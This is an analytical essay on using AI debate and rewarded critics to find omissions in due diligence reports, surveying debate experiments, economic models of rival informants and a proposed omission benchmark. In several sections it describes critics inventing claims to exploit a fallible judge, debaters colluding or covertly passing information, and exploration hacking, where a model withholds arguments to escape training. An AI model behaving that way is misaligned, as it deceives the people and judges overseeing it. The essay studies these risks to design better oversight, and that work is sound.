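In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) test models on mathematics by having critics look for errors that a judge can confirm from a short excerpt. A confirmed error shows that the answer is wrong, but if no critic finds one, they say explicitly that the answer has only survived those critics, with that judge and that budget. Omissions are a little harder to confirm than errors because the judge must also check that the item appears nowhere in the report, which is easy with a list of 40 entries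 but slow with 300 pages of prose.

If a debate is scored only as a win or a loss, it can also end after the critic names one omission, since one is enough to defeat the report. A buyer who wants to know about every omission should reward the critic for each one it names.

### Setting the reward and the penalty

Suppose the critic gains r for each omission that the judge upholds and loses c for each false alarm. If p is the critic's confidence that the judge will uphold a claim, making the claim pays on average when

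p·r − (1 − p)·c > 0, or p > c / (r + c)

With r = 1 and c = 0.25, the critic should name anything it thinks has more than a 20% chance of being a genuine omission.

To see how much the penalty matters, suppose the report lacks ten liabilities and the critic has 131 suspicions. It is 95% confident about two of them, 60% about three, 30% about six, 10% about 20 and 2% about the remaining 100. If these figures are accurate and a lawyer needs 20 minutes to check each claim, the results are

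| Penalty c, with r = 1 | Confidence needed | Claims made | Genuine omissions expected | Lawyer's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 131 | 9.5 | 44 hours |
| 0.05 | 5% | 31 | 7.5 | 10 hours |
| 0.25 | 20% | 11 | 5.5 | 4 hours |
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 3.7 | 2 hours |
| 4 | 80% | 2 | 1.9 | 40 minutes |
| 20 | 95.2% | 0 | 0 | none |

With a low penalty, the critic gives the judge too many weak claims, and with the highest penalty it reports no omissions even when the report lacks ten liabilities.

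A claim is worth checking if the chance that it is genuine, multiplied by what the buyer would save, exceeds the cost of the check. If a check costs €100 and knowing about an omitted liability would save €250,000, any claim with more than a 0.04% chance of being genuine is worth checking. The lawyers will usually run out of time long before they reach claims that unlikely, so it makes sense to keep the penalty low, have the critic rank its claims, and check them in that order.

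The calculation assumes that the critic's confidence is accurate. If the judge upholds only 20% of the claims that the critic rated at 60%, the critic will raise far more false alarms than the buyer intended. The buyer can check this by recording the critic's ratings and the judge's verdicts.

A more serious problem is that the critic's reward depends on the judge's verdict, not on the truth. If the judge wrongly upholds a quarter of false claims, then with r = 1 and c = 0.25 the critic gains an average of 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.06, from each claim it invents. The critic gains by inventing claims whenever the judge's error rate on false claims is above the confidence threshold, so a low penalty requires a careful judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained debaters against an AI judge, concludes that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge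 unless restricted. The researchers limited arguments to 150 words, though they would prefer a remedy that leaves critics freer to explain themselves.

These rewards change a model's behaviour only if someone trains the model with them. A buyer who uses an already trained model can describe the scoring rule in the prompt, but the model receives no actual reward or penalty and may not act as the formula predicts. The buyer can pay a human critic for each valid omission the critic names.

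### Writers who pad

The buyer may also want to penalise the writer for each omission. If the penalty is m for an omission and s for an unnecessary entry, the writer should include any item whose chance of being material is above s / (m + s). If unnecessary entries carry no penalty, the writer's safest choice is to include everything in the data room.

A perfect judge does not prevent padding. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had models explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request by naming facts that were enough to settle the decision, and no unnecessary ones. A program could check every answer exactly. Even so, a small model padded its answers when the researchers trained it with a reward that put sufficiency and recall ahead of brevity.

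Models that had received no such training did better when given one added sentence instructing them to remove any fact they could without changing the decision. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's share of exact answers from 58% to 75%. A buyer could similarly tell the writer of a due diligence report to delete every entry that would not change the decision to buy. But Haiku had a tool that tested whether the remaining facts were enough, while the writer would have to guess.

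*PRISM* (2026) describes a reward meant to prevent both omissions and padding. The task was to work out from a model's internal activity which instructions it had received. Coverage had a weight of 1.0 and false items a weight of 0.4, because an auditor can see a false item but not a missing one. The reward also fell by 0.15 for each entry beyond one and a half times the true number of instructions, and for each entry short of half that number. This rule worked in training because the researchers knew the true number. A buyer doesn't know it, but could set a fixed limit on the number of entries.

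Padding may not even improve recall. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tested five models on explaining events in motor races from data. When the models were told to state every fact the data supported, their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two of the five improved.

A padded report also makes the critic's work harder, because if the critic says the guarantee is missing and it appears on page 280 of an appendix, the critic has raised a false alarm. The judge can prevent this by counting an item as reported only if it is in the main list.

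### What a critic's silence is worth

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the report omits something material, and a critic who finds such an omission 40% of the time. The critic names nothing. If π is the initial chance of an omission and d the critic's detection rate, the chance that something is still missing is

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd) = (0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.24) = 47%

The buyer first thought an omission likely and now puts the chance at 47%. The critic would need a detection rate of more than 96% to bring that down to 5%. A second silent critic would lower the chance to 35% if its misses were independent of the first's, but would leave it at 47% if it missed exactly what the first missed.

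The detection rate depends on both the penalty and the critic's ability. With a penalty of 20, the critic in the table above would never name anything, so its silence would leave the chance at 60%. Anyone who reports that a critic found no omissions should also report the reward and penalty.

How long the critic searched also matters. A lawyer who earns €2,000 per valid omission, and whose time is worth €300 an hour, should stop when the chance of finding one in the next hour falls below 15%. A buyer who could save €250,000 from a find would want the search to continue until that chance fell to about 0.12%. If the lawyer reports nothing, the buyer can conclude only that another hour of searching was not worth €300 to the lawyer. A limit on an AI critic's steps or computation has a similar effect.

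A reward large enough to justify one search may be too small to justify the next. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) models people who search for evidence in stages. With the figures above, a search that costs €1,000 has a 24% chance of finding an omission, so the reward must be at least €4,170. If that search fails, an omission is less likely to exist, and an equally good second search has a 19% chance of finding one, so the reward must be at least €5,280. With a fixed reward of €5,000, the critic would stop after one failed search, although the chance of an omission would still be 47%.

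Experiments with people also suggest that the price of searching affects how much opponents search. In *Information gatekeepers* (2011), opponents gathered more information when it was cheap for them and expensive for the other side.

### What economists say about rival informants

Courts rely on opposing lawyers, and economists have studied when such rivalry brings out everything a decision maker needs to know. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers parties who can hide facts but can't falsify them. A decision maker who understands the subject and knows what each party wants may need only one party, because they can draw conclusions from what that party doesn't disclose. A less sophisticated or less informed decision maker can't do this, and competition between parties does not generally make up for it. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently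 opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for expertise.

The central condition, as Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise it in *Competition in Persuasion*, is that for every possible state of the facts, at least one party must want the decision maker to know it. A buyer could apply this by asking whether anyone involved would gain from disclosing a forgotten guarantee, as a critic rewarded for each omission they name would.

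These theories mostly concern parties who already have the facts. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) asks how to motivate people to look for facts. As Beniers and colleagues explain it, a single investigator whose pay depends on the final decision has little reason to look for evidence on both sides, because conflicting findings cancel out. If the investigator finds a guarantee and then an insurance policy that covers it, the decision is the same as if the investigator had found nothing. Two advocates, one looking for reasons to buy and the other for reasons not to, don't have this problem.

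Dewatripont and Tirole's case for two advocates assumes that pay can depend only on the decision. If a judge can rule on each omission, the buyer can pay for each one found, and one critic can profit from both the guarantee and the policy. The case for two advocates is therefore strongest when the reward depends on a single verdict about the whole report.

Beniers and colleagues add that if two advocates search at the same time and one finds something early, the other may lose the incentive to continue. If the second starts after the first has finished, the decision maker can adjust the second advocate's reward to what the first has found, which costs less but takes longer. A critic who reads a finished report also searches second.

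#### Opposed interests

A scoring rule can give an AI writer and an AI critic opposing interests in the score, but it is uncertain whether the trained models will then pursue only the score. According to *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), the original debate paper mentions that one side's gain is the other's loss but does not analyse the resulting game.

#### Access to the evidence

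Opposed interests are not enough to bring out damaging facts if neither side can reveal them. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two drug companies that each decide whether to publish how well their own drug works. If both publish, each sells to 34% of customers, and if neither does, each sells to 25%. If only one publishes, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. Each company therefore does better by not publishing, whatever the other does. If each could publish the results for the other's drug, the results for both drugs could come out.

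If two AI writers competing to produce the better report could each discuss only their own, neither would gain by admitting a gap. Each needs to be able to criticize the other's report, with access to the same documents and search tools the other writer used. Without that access, a critic may have no way to find an omitted side agreement, however large the reward for reporting it.

#### A judge who can verify

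Milgrom and Roberts assume that the decision maker can verify what the parties disclose. A judge can open the annex to confirm that a guarantee exists, but may need a specialist to say whether a comfort letter is binding. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can obscure useful information with useless messages, which is unrealistic for a lawyer with 131 claims to check.

The writer should have a chance to reply before the judge rules. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) model a trial in which one party presents a piece of evidence and the court can't tell whether that party is hiding another. The opponent asks questions designed to suggest that it is. If the party can't respond, some honest parties look dishonest. In their simplest case, the questioning doesn't change how many mistakes the court makes, but more of them favour the opponent. The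 party also has less reason to gather evidence, since it is less likely to win, and the court's decisions get worse. Letting the party's own lawyer ask further questions reduces the errors, but the party still has less reason to gather evidence than it would without the opponent's questions.

A critic who complains that the environmental section is "suspiciously short" does much the same as that opponent. The buyer can avoid most such claims by rewarding the critic only for naming specific missing items. The writer can then reply with a page number or a release document, which the judge can check.

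### When both sides can lose

Rewarding the writer and critic together when they agree on a good report, or penalising both when they leave the judge confused, could encourage collusion, though it may seem fairer. Irving and colleagues warn that rewarding both for honesty would let them collude, since the judge has no independent way to recognise honesty. If both gain when the judge calls the report complete, the critic has a reason to keep quiet about the guarantee.

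Penalising both has a less obvious drawback. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes Vojtech Kovarik's argument about a flaw that is real but hard to explain. Suppose the critic has a 50% chance of winning if it doesn't mention a complicated guarantee. If it does, there is a 10% chance that the judge becomes confused. Otherwise, the critic's chance of winning rises to 55%.

| What happens if the judge is confused | Critic's expected score if it says nothing | Critic's expected score if it names the guarantee |
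|---|---|---|
| Draw, worth half a win | 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 |
| Both sides lose | 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 |

A rule meant to encourage clarity would make the critic leave out a genuine omission.

The usual remedy is a *zero-sum* game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. The buyer can make the earlier rewards zero-sum by charging the writer r for each valid omission and paying the writer c for each false alarm. But a writer could then profit by hiding a liability where the critic will overlook it and call it missing, which is another reason to require that liabilities appear in the main list.

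*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a game that is not zero-sum. A debater gains one point for an argument that seems to defeat the previous one and loses two points if the next argument defeats it. A debater who concedes loses no points, which is meant to make an honest concession more attractive than a dishonest reply. Under this scoring, a critic can expect to gain points by naming an omission only if the chance of convincing the judge is more than twice the chance that the writer will then refute the claim, rightly or wrongly.

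This could work if false replies are hard to make convincing. If the writer can find a plausible answer to anything, the critic is safest conceding at once, even when the report lacks the guarantee. It would do the same with a complete report, so the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart. In a later edit, the essay's author acknowledges giving little argument for preferring this scoring to a zero-sum game. The zero-sum version seems safer for checking omissions.

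### Omissions that neither side mentions

Even under a zero-sum score, the critic has some choice about which omissions to name. If three are enough to win the debate, it can leave out a fourth without losing anything. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this freedom mathematically. In its model, a debater wins with the correct answer and accurate enough statements, but slants those statements slightly to pass on information about something else. The slant in each round can be too small to affect the result, yet the information adds up over many rounds.

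They studied what a debater reveals, not what it conceals, so the claim that the same freedom would let a debater hide an omission is an inference. As a partial remedy, they have the opposing debater look for discrepancies that persist across rounds, and they give less weight to debaters that repeatedly deviate from human judgements. They say these measures limit the strategy they studied, but not every misuse of a debate.

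People can have similar motives. Suppose the buyer's report comes from a law firm that once advised the company on its loans, and the critic is a firm that advised the bank. Years ago, both approved the annex that contains the guarantee, so both might prefer not to draw attention to it. Gentzkow and Kamenica mention a related case, in which each party stays quiet because speaking would prompt others to reveal something worse.

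Rewarding the critic for each valid omission it names, instead of for one overall win, gives it a reason to name the fourth omission. The buyer can also add a critic with no connection to either side. Either remedy may fail if a party cares more about hiding the omitted fact than about the reward.

### An opponent with the same blind spot

A critic can't name an omission it hasn't noticed, however large the reward. Irving and colleagues want the two debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. Their simplest solution is to use the same model on both sides. This is a poor choice for finding omissions, because the critic will tend to miss whatever the writer missed.

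They also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity. This might expose a guarantee that the writer considered and left out, but not one the writer never recognised as a liability.

As with a second search, using a specialist lawyer or a different method is probably a bigger change than using another developer's model. The critic also has to be good enough to help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that, on code and logic problems, a critic helped only when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

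### Disputes over materiality

The writer may agree that the guarantee exists and that the report omits it, but argue that the omission doesn't matter because the subsidiary is healthy. The judge can no longer settle the question by opening a document. Marro and colleagues warn that their method is less suited to subjective questions.

It helps if the judge decides separately whether the item is real, whether the report omits it, and whether it meets the written test of materiality. With a test such as €250,000 within five years, the last question becomes a dispute about an amount and a probability. For arguments that depend on probabilities, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack only overconfidence. They also consider having the judge award a score between −1 and 1 instead of a simple win. The buyer could use such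 a score to give the opponent more credit for naming a large guarantee than a borderline one.

Small items are harder to handle because they may matter only together. Eleven equipment leases of €40,000 each fall below the threshold but total €440,000. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate follows one line of argument, while many judgements depend on combining several. They suggest that one side summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works well for simple sums. The buyer can let the critic name the eleven leases as a single omission, with a total that the writer can dispute.

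Marro and colleagues use a panel of AI judges and send a claim to people unless the panel is unanimous. They discard cases that remain unresolved. A buyer shouldn't discard unresolved omissions, since a disputed guarantee may still cost money. Adding it to the report and labeling it as disputed would be better.

### The assumptions in a safety case

Some researchers hope debate can do more than check single reports. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), whose lead authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), outlines how a developer might argue that a very capable AI system is safe to use. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research. The developer would use debate to train the agent to be honest. The argument has four steps: the agent has learned to play the debate game well,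 playing well means being right most of the time, further training during use keeps the error rate low, and the remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first step depends on what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee. Training can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries, so a critic that never names a certain kind of omission is never rewarded for it and can't learn to do it. They mainly worry about *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately avoids a rewarding strategy so that training won't reinforce it. One of their examples is a debater that withholds good counterarguments because it doesn't want people to know about them. A critic that unintentionally overlooks a kind of omission could produce the same result. In either case, the critic's score would stop improving, and the developer might conclude that it had learned to find everything.

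They propose several tests, including these two:

- Sample many answers from a model that the developer already trusts, and see whether the best of them would have earned a higher reward. A trusted model that sometimes names missing guarantees would expose a critic that never does.
- Keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the critic then finds new kinds of omission and the writer's reward falls, the earlier training had left good arguments untried.

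Both tests have gaps, because the trusted model may share the blind spot and a critic that is deliberately holding back may keep doing so. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust exploration guarantee, and they expect it to require new ways of examining a model's internal workings.

The case also assumes that human judgements are reliable enough. Random mistakes should even out over training, but systematic ones won't. If judges always regard comfort letters as harmless, critics will learn not to mention them.

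A further assumption is that debaters can't win with an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither side can find in practice. A claim of completeness can easily become one. For example, the writer might say that none of 3,000 documents contains another material liability. The critic may have good reason, perhaps an overlap estimate, to think that at least one does, but it loses if it can't say which.

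Buhl and colleagues hope that *prover–estimator debate* will help. In this method, one side divides its claim into smaller ones and the other gives each a probability. Later work, such as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), treats the method as progress on the problem. It would let a critic express doubt about the loan annexes without naming a specific guarantee. But the method requires that small changes in the probabilities don't alter the overall answer, and completeness claims often fail this requirement. If each of the 3,000 documents independently has a 99.9% chance of containing nothing further, the chance that all of them are clear is about 5%. At 99.99% each, it is 74%. The judge would have to distinguish between these two per-document probabilities, which differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For questions this sensitive, the method returns no answer, which is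 safe but doesn't help the buyer.

The safety case also applies only where a few mistakes do little damage, which may be true of routine literature reviews but not of buying a company. For the agent's research papers, the case adds a stricter check, under which a paper is usable only if it passes every one of several debates. UK AISI's sample questions for these debates are whether the paper contains untrue claims and whether it is informative. A paper could pass on both and still leave out a result that would change the reader's mind. UK AISI lists misleading but not false statements among the things that could defeat the argument, and describes the whole argument as not "that strong with current techniques".

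## What debate experiments show about withheld evidence

Suppose the AI system that wrote the due diligence report also answers the buyer's questions about it. Every answer may be true, and the buyer may still misjudge the company because none of the answers mentions the guarantee. An opponent who can search the same data room could point out the guarantee. Several experiments test a simpler version, in which a judge must answer a question about a text that only the debaters can read.

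### Debate and consultancy

A judge who does well after a debate might have done just as well after hearing only one side. To find out what the opponent adds, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser. A random draw decides whether the adviser defends the right answer or a wrong one. The adviser may write and quote twice as much per turn as one debater, so both formats allow the same amount of text per round. If judges are more accurate after debates, the opponent is the likely reason.

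Consultancy resembles the way people usually use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this point about anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as a buyer must after reading a single report. But we hope a real adviser is wrong less than half the time, so beating consultancy is a fairly weak test.

### Questions about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues held debates on difficult questions about science fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. The debaters and judges were 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The judges never saw the story. Debaters could show them short quotes, which the software marked as genuine, but the quotes allowed in each round amounted to less than 2% of an average story.

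Khan, Hughes and colleagues repeated the test with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo drafted 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one it rated most persuasive. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo also served as a judge, without access to the story.

| Debaters and advisers | Judges | Right after debate | Right after consultancy | Right with no help |
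|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

An opponent helped in all three cases. It did not help when Michael and colleagues used the older GPT-4 as debater and adviser, perhaps because that model was not good enough at arguing or deceiving.

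Khan and colleagues then read the transcript of every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies. In 74% of those cases, they had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. These advisers quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. Judges often asked for contrary evidence, didn't get it, and couldn't tell whether the story contained none or the adviser was hiding it. Similarly, a buyer whose report mentions no environmental claims can't tell whether there are none or the report omits them.

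People chose the wrong answer in only 12% of debates. In 67% of those cases, the debater defending the right answer had chosen quotes poorly, often leaving out one that would have settled the question.

Multiplying these percentages shows that judges went wrong after failing to extract the key evidence in about 16% of all consultancies, and after the right side chose its quotes poorly in about 8% of all debates. The two categories are not exactly equivalent, but having an opponent seems to have roughly halved the mistakes caused by missing evidence. Anyone checking a report could still fail in the same way as the debaters, who had the whole story and knew which answer to defend but overlooked the best passage. Newer models would probably choose better quotes, but they would also have more to search, because a data room is much larger than a short story.

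Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters between rounds. AI judges did better when they saw only quotes than when they also saw the debaters' arguments, because the arguments helped the side that was wrong. A buyer should therefore have the critic show the judge the clause itself, with as little argument as possible.

### When the judge can read the source

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of them, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. The debaters were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were four models ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

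On the tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. All except Gemma 7B also did better after debate than when they answered without help. But every judge did best when it read the article. Letting the judge of a claimed omission open the loan agreement would therefore probably help more than another round of argument.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy but did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. The benefit in the other experiments may therefore have come more from the evidence debaters provided than from their reasoning about it.

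Kenton and colleagues also tested an adviser that defends the answer it believes. Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the adviser, chose the right answer 88% of the time on the tasks with a hidden article. Judges who heard only this adviser were more accurate overall than judges who also heard an opponent. But when the adviser chose wrongly, judges who also heard an opponent noticed far more often.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose an adviser is right 88% of the time. A judge who always believes the adviser is also right 88% of the time, but never catches a mistake. Now suppose an opponent's arguments lead the judge to accept only 90% of the adviser's right answers but reject half of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls to 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.5, or 85%. A buyer who could lose millions on one missed guarantee may reasonably prefer the judge who hears the opponent.

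### Better judges and trained debaters

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers, or consultants, became more persuasive. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* notes that the AI judge in that comparison believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look especially bad. In follow-up work led by Samuel Arnesen, researchers trained a judge with better-calibrated confidence and trained a Llama model to win debates. Debate was still the only format in which stronger arguments significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

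Later studies used questions about the real world instead of unfamiliar stories. Judges in these studies bring their own knowledge and opinions, as a buyer's lawyers would, but it is less clear what evidence they lack.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o acted either as two opposing debaters or as one adviser, with reference sources to cite in both formats. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The judges completed 448 sessions in each format.

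| Judges | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The overall advantage of about 10 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 4.7-point advantage among sceptical judges alone could be.

The average for consultancy combines two large effects that cancel out. According to the published breakdown, an adviser who defended the truth raised the judges' accuracy from 62% to 84%, and one who defended a falsehood lowered it from 61% to 37%. Judges who began with the right answer and then heard a misleading adviser changed their minds about half the time.

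Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the arguments, but did not count the evidence each side left out. Debaters used conflicting evidence for about 67% of claims in both models' classifications, compared with 43% to 56% for single advisers. The lowest figures were for advisers defending falsehoods. This fits the idea that an opponent brings out evidence one side would leave out, although some of the difference comes from the format, since only debaters have an opponent to contradict.

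AI judges also benefited from debate. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates, about as often as people were, and 78.5% when the researchers told it to take on a participant's background and views. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B was 19 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

### When the judge already knows

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported less consistent results for AI judges. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Neither debater had a private text, but the human judges were not experts, so the debaters could still tell them things they did not know.

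Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. This improvement is statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left more room for improvement. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The published percentages imply roughly 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could also be chance.

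The results for AI judges depended on the model. The table shows leading companies' models when the researchers gave them no opinion to start from:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Only the change for GPT-5.2 is statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate after consultancy. Three small open models did worse after debates, including Gemma 3 4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

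Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The AI judges probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to gain from debate and could still be persuaded by a bad argument. The researchers did not test this idea directly, but if it is right, a critic should be most useful when it points to a document the judge has not read, and least useful when both sides argue about whether a well-known risk matters.

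The researchers also compared ways of combining several judges' opinions. When groups of people voted separately after a debate and each vote was weighted by the voter's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question afterwards did not raise accuracy further. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus. For a disputed omission, it therefore seems better to collect independent votes than to have the judges talk until they agree.

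### A critic with no private evidence

In a May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the study does not test the effect of hiding evidence from a judge. It is still relevant because its format resembles the review of a report. One model solves a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. The critic can agree without automatically losing.

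They compared debate with an adviser who defends its own solution, using a 0-to-100 score that gives equal weight to verdicts of "right" and "wrong":

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
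| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic helped mainly by reducing the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement added nothing. For the more capable coding pair, a second independent adviser did not help as much as the critic, so extra computation alone does not explain the critic's benefit.

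Without a critic, the judge in the gpt-oss pair worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and tended to summarise what the two sides had said. A lawyer who receives a confident list of omissions may likewise be tempted to skip the annexes. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions and only rarely invented objections. This is encouraging about false alarms, but it made a critic's approval weak evidence that a solution was right, and a critic rewarded for every omission it reports might behave differently.

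### Why accuracy does not measure omissions

Most of these experiments ask the judge to choose between two answers or to accept or reject one. The debaters' task is therefore easier than a completeness check, because they know from the question what to look for. A debater who must show that the captain lied can search the story for lies, but the critic of a due diligence report isn't told to look for a missing guarantee in the annex to the 2019 loan agreement.

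In the experiments where the text is hidden from the judge, both debaters can read all of it, and it is short. If one side leaves out a passage, the other can always find it. A critic who searches a data room, however, may never open the file that contains the omitted evidence.

The score is also a problem because one good quote can win a debate, so a judge can reach the right verdict while most of the relevant evidence stays hidden. For example, two critics might each review 100 reports. Half of the reports are complete, and the other half each omit four material liabilities. The judge calls a report incomplete whenever the critic names something that appears to be missing.

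| | Critic X | Critic Y |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reports in which the critic finds an omission | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Omissions found in each of those reports | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Complete reports with a false alarm | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Judge's accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Share of all omissions found | 22.5% | 60% |

X is better by the measure used in the debate experiments. But a buyer who wants to know what the company owes would choose Y, because Y finds 120 of the 200 missing liabilities and X finds only 45.

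The judge's accuracy also depends on how many reports are complete. If 95 of 100 real reports omit something material, a judge who calls every report incomplete without reading it will be right 95% of the time.

### An experiment that would measure them

To test critics on omissions directly, researchers could take open-ended reports, remove known material items from some of them, and leave others complete. They could then use the same underlying model in four ways:

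| Method | What the model sees | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviewer | Report and data room | A request to name what is missing |
| Reviewer with a scoring rule | Report and data room | The same request, plus a description of the reward and penalty |
| Rewarded critic | Report and data room | Earlier training with that reward and penalty |
| Second search | Data room only | A request to list every material liability, which someone then compares with the report |

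Comparing the ordinary reviewer with the rewarded critic would show whether the reward helps. The reviewer with a scoring rule would show whether describing the reward works as well as training with it, which matters to a buyer who can't train a model. The second search would show whether reading the report helps a model find gaps or steers it towards topics the writer already covered.

All four methods should have the same budget per report, including the judge's time. The researchers could state the cost of training the critic separately, since that cost per report falls as a company checks more reports.

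The main results should be the share of removed items that each method finds (its recall) and the number of false alarms it raises. A model can find more by guessing more, so each method should rank its claims to let researchers compare recall at the same number of false alarms. Some claims will name real omissions that nobody planted. A judge should check these separately, and they should not count as false alarms.

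The researchers should score the critic against the list of removed items rather than rely only on a judge's verdicts. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The test reports should differ from those used in training.

It would also be worth letting the writer reply to a randomly chosen half of the claims, to see whether replies help the judge reject false omissions or persuade it to dismiss real ones. Speaking order may matter too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favoured whoever spoke second when debaters took turns, though Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect of order on accuracy.

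Such a test would not need to be very large. If an ordinary reviewer finds 25% of the removed items and a rewarded critic finds 35%, a test with about 330 removed items per method, or 110 reports with three items missing from each, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would need more reports if items in the same report are similarly hard to find, but fewer if every method is tested on the same reports.

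Existing studies have already run parts of this experiment. Elasky and colleagues compared a critic with a second adviser at similar cost, but scored only a single verdict on each answer. Fox and colleagues removed known facts from medical notes and measured both detection and false alarms, but did not reward their reviewers. Their separate-steps system resembles a second search, because the model that lists the important facts sees only the transcript. Adding a rewarded critic to their benchmark, with the same budget per note, would be a relatively cheap first step.

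## Measuring how well a check catches omissions

A critic's report of three omissions, or none, is hard to interpret unless the buyer knows what share of omissions the critic usually finds. The buyer can measure this by removing known items from a report and counting how many the critic notices. The buyer can also read a sample of what the searches rejected, compare the report with someone else's list, and inspect a log of what the models opened.

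### Removing known items

A *seeded omission* is a material item that someone removes from a report on purpose. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a material liability whose source is in the data room.
2. Delete it from a copy of the report, along with every total, cross-reference and passing mention that would give it away.
3. Run the check exactly as on a real report, without revealing that anything is missing.
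4. Count the liability as found only if the check names it. A remark that the loans section looks thin doesn't count.

The second step is difficult. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove all trace of a fact from a medical note, 44% of their attempts failed, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Someone who did not make the deletion should therefore read the altered copy before the test.

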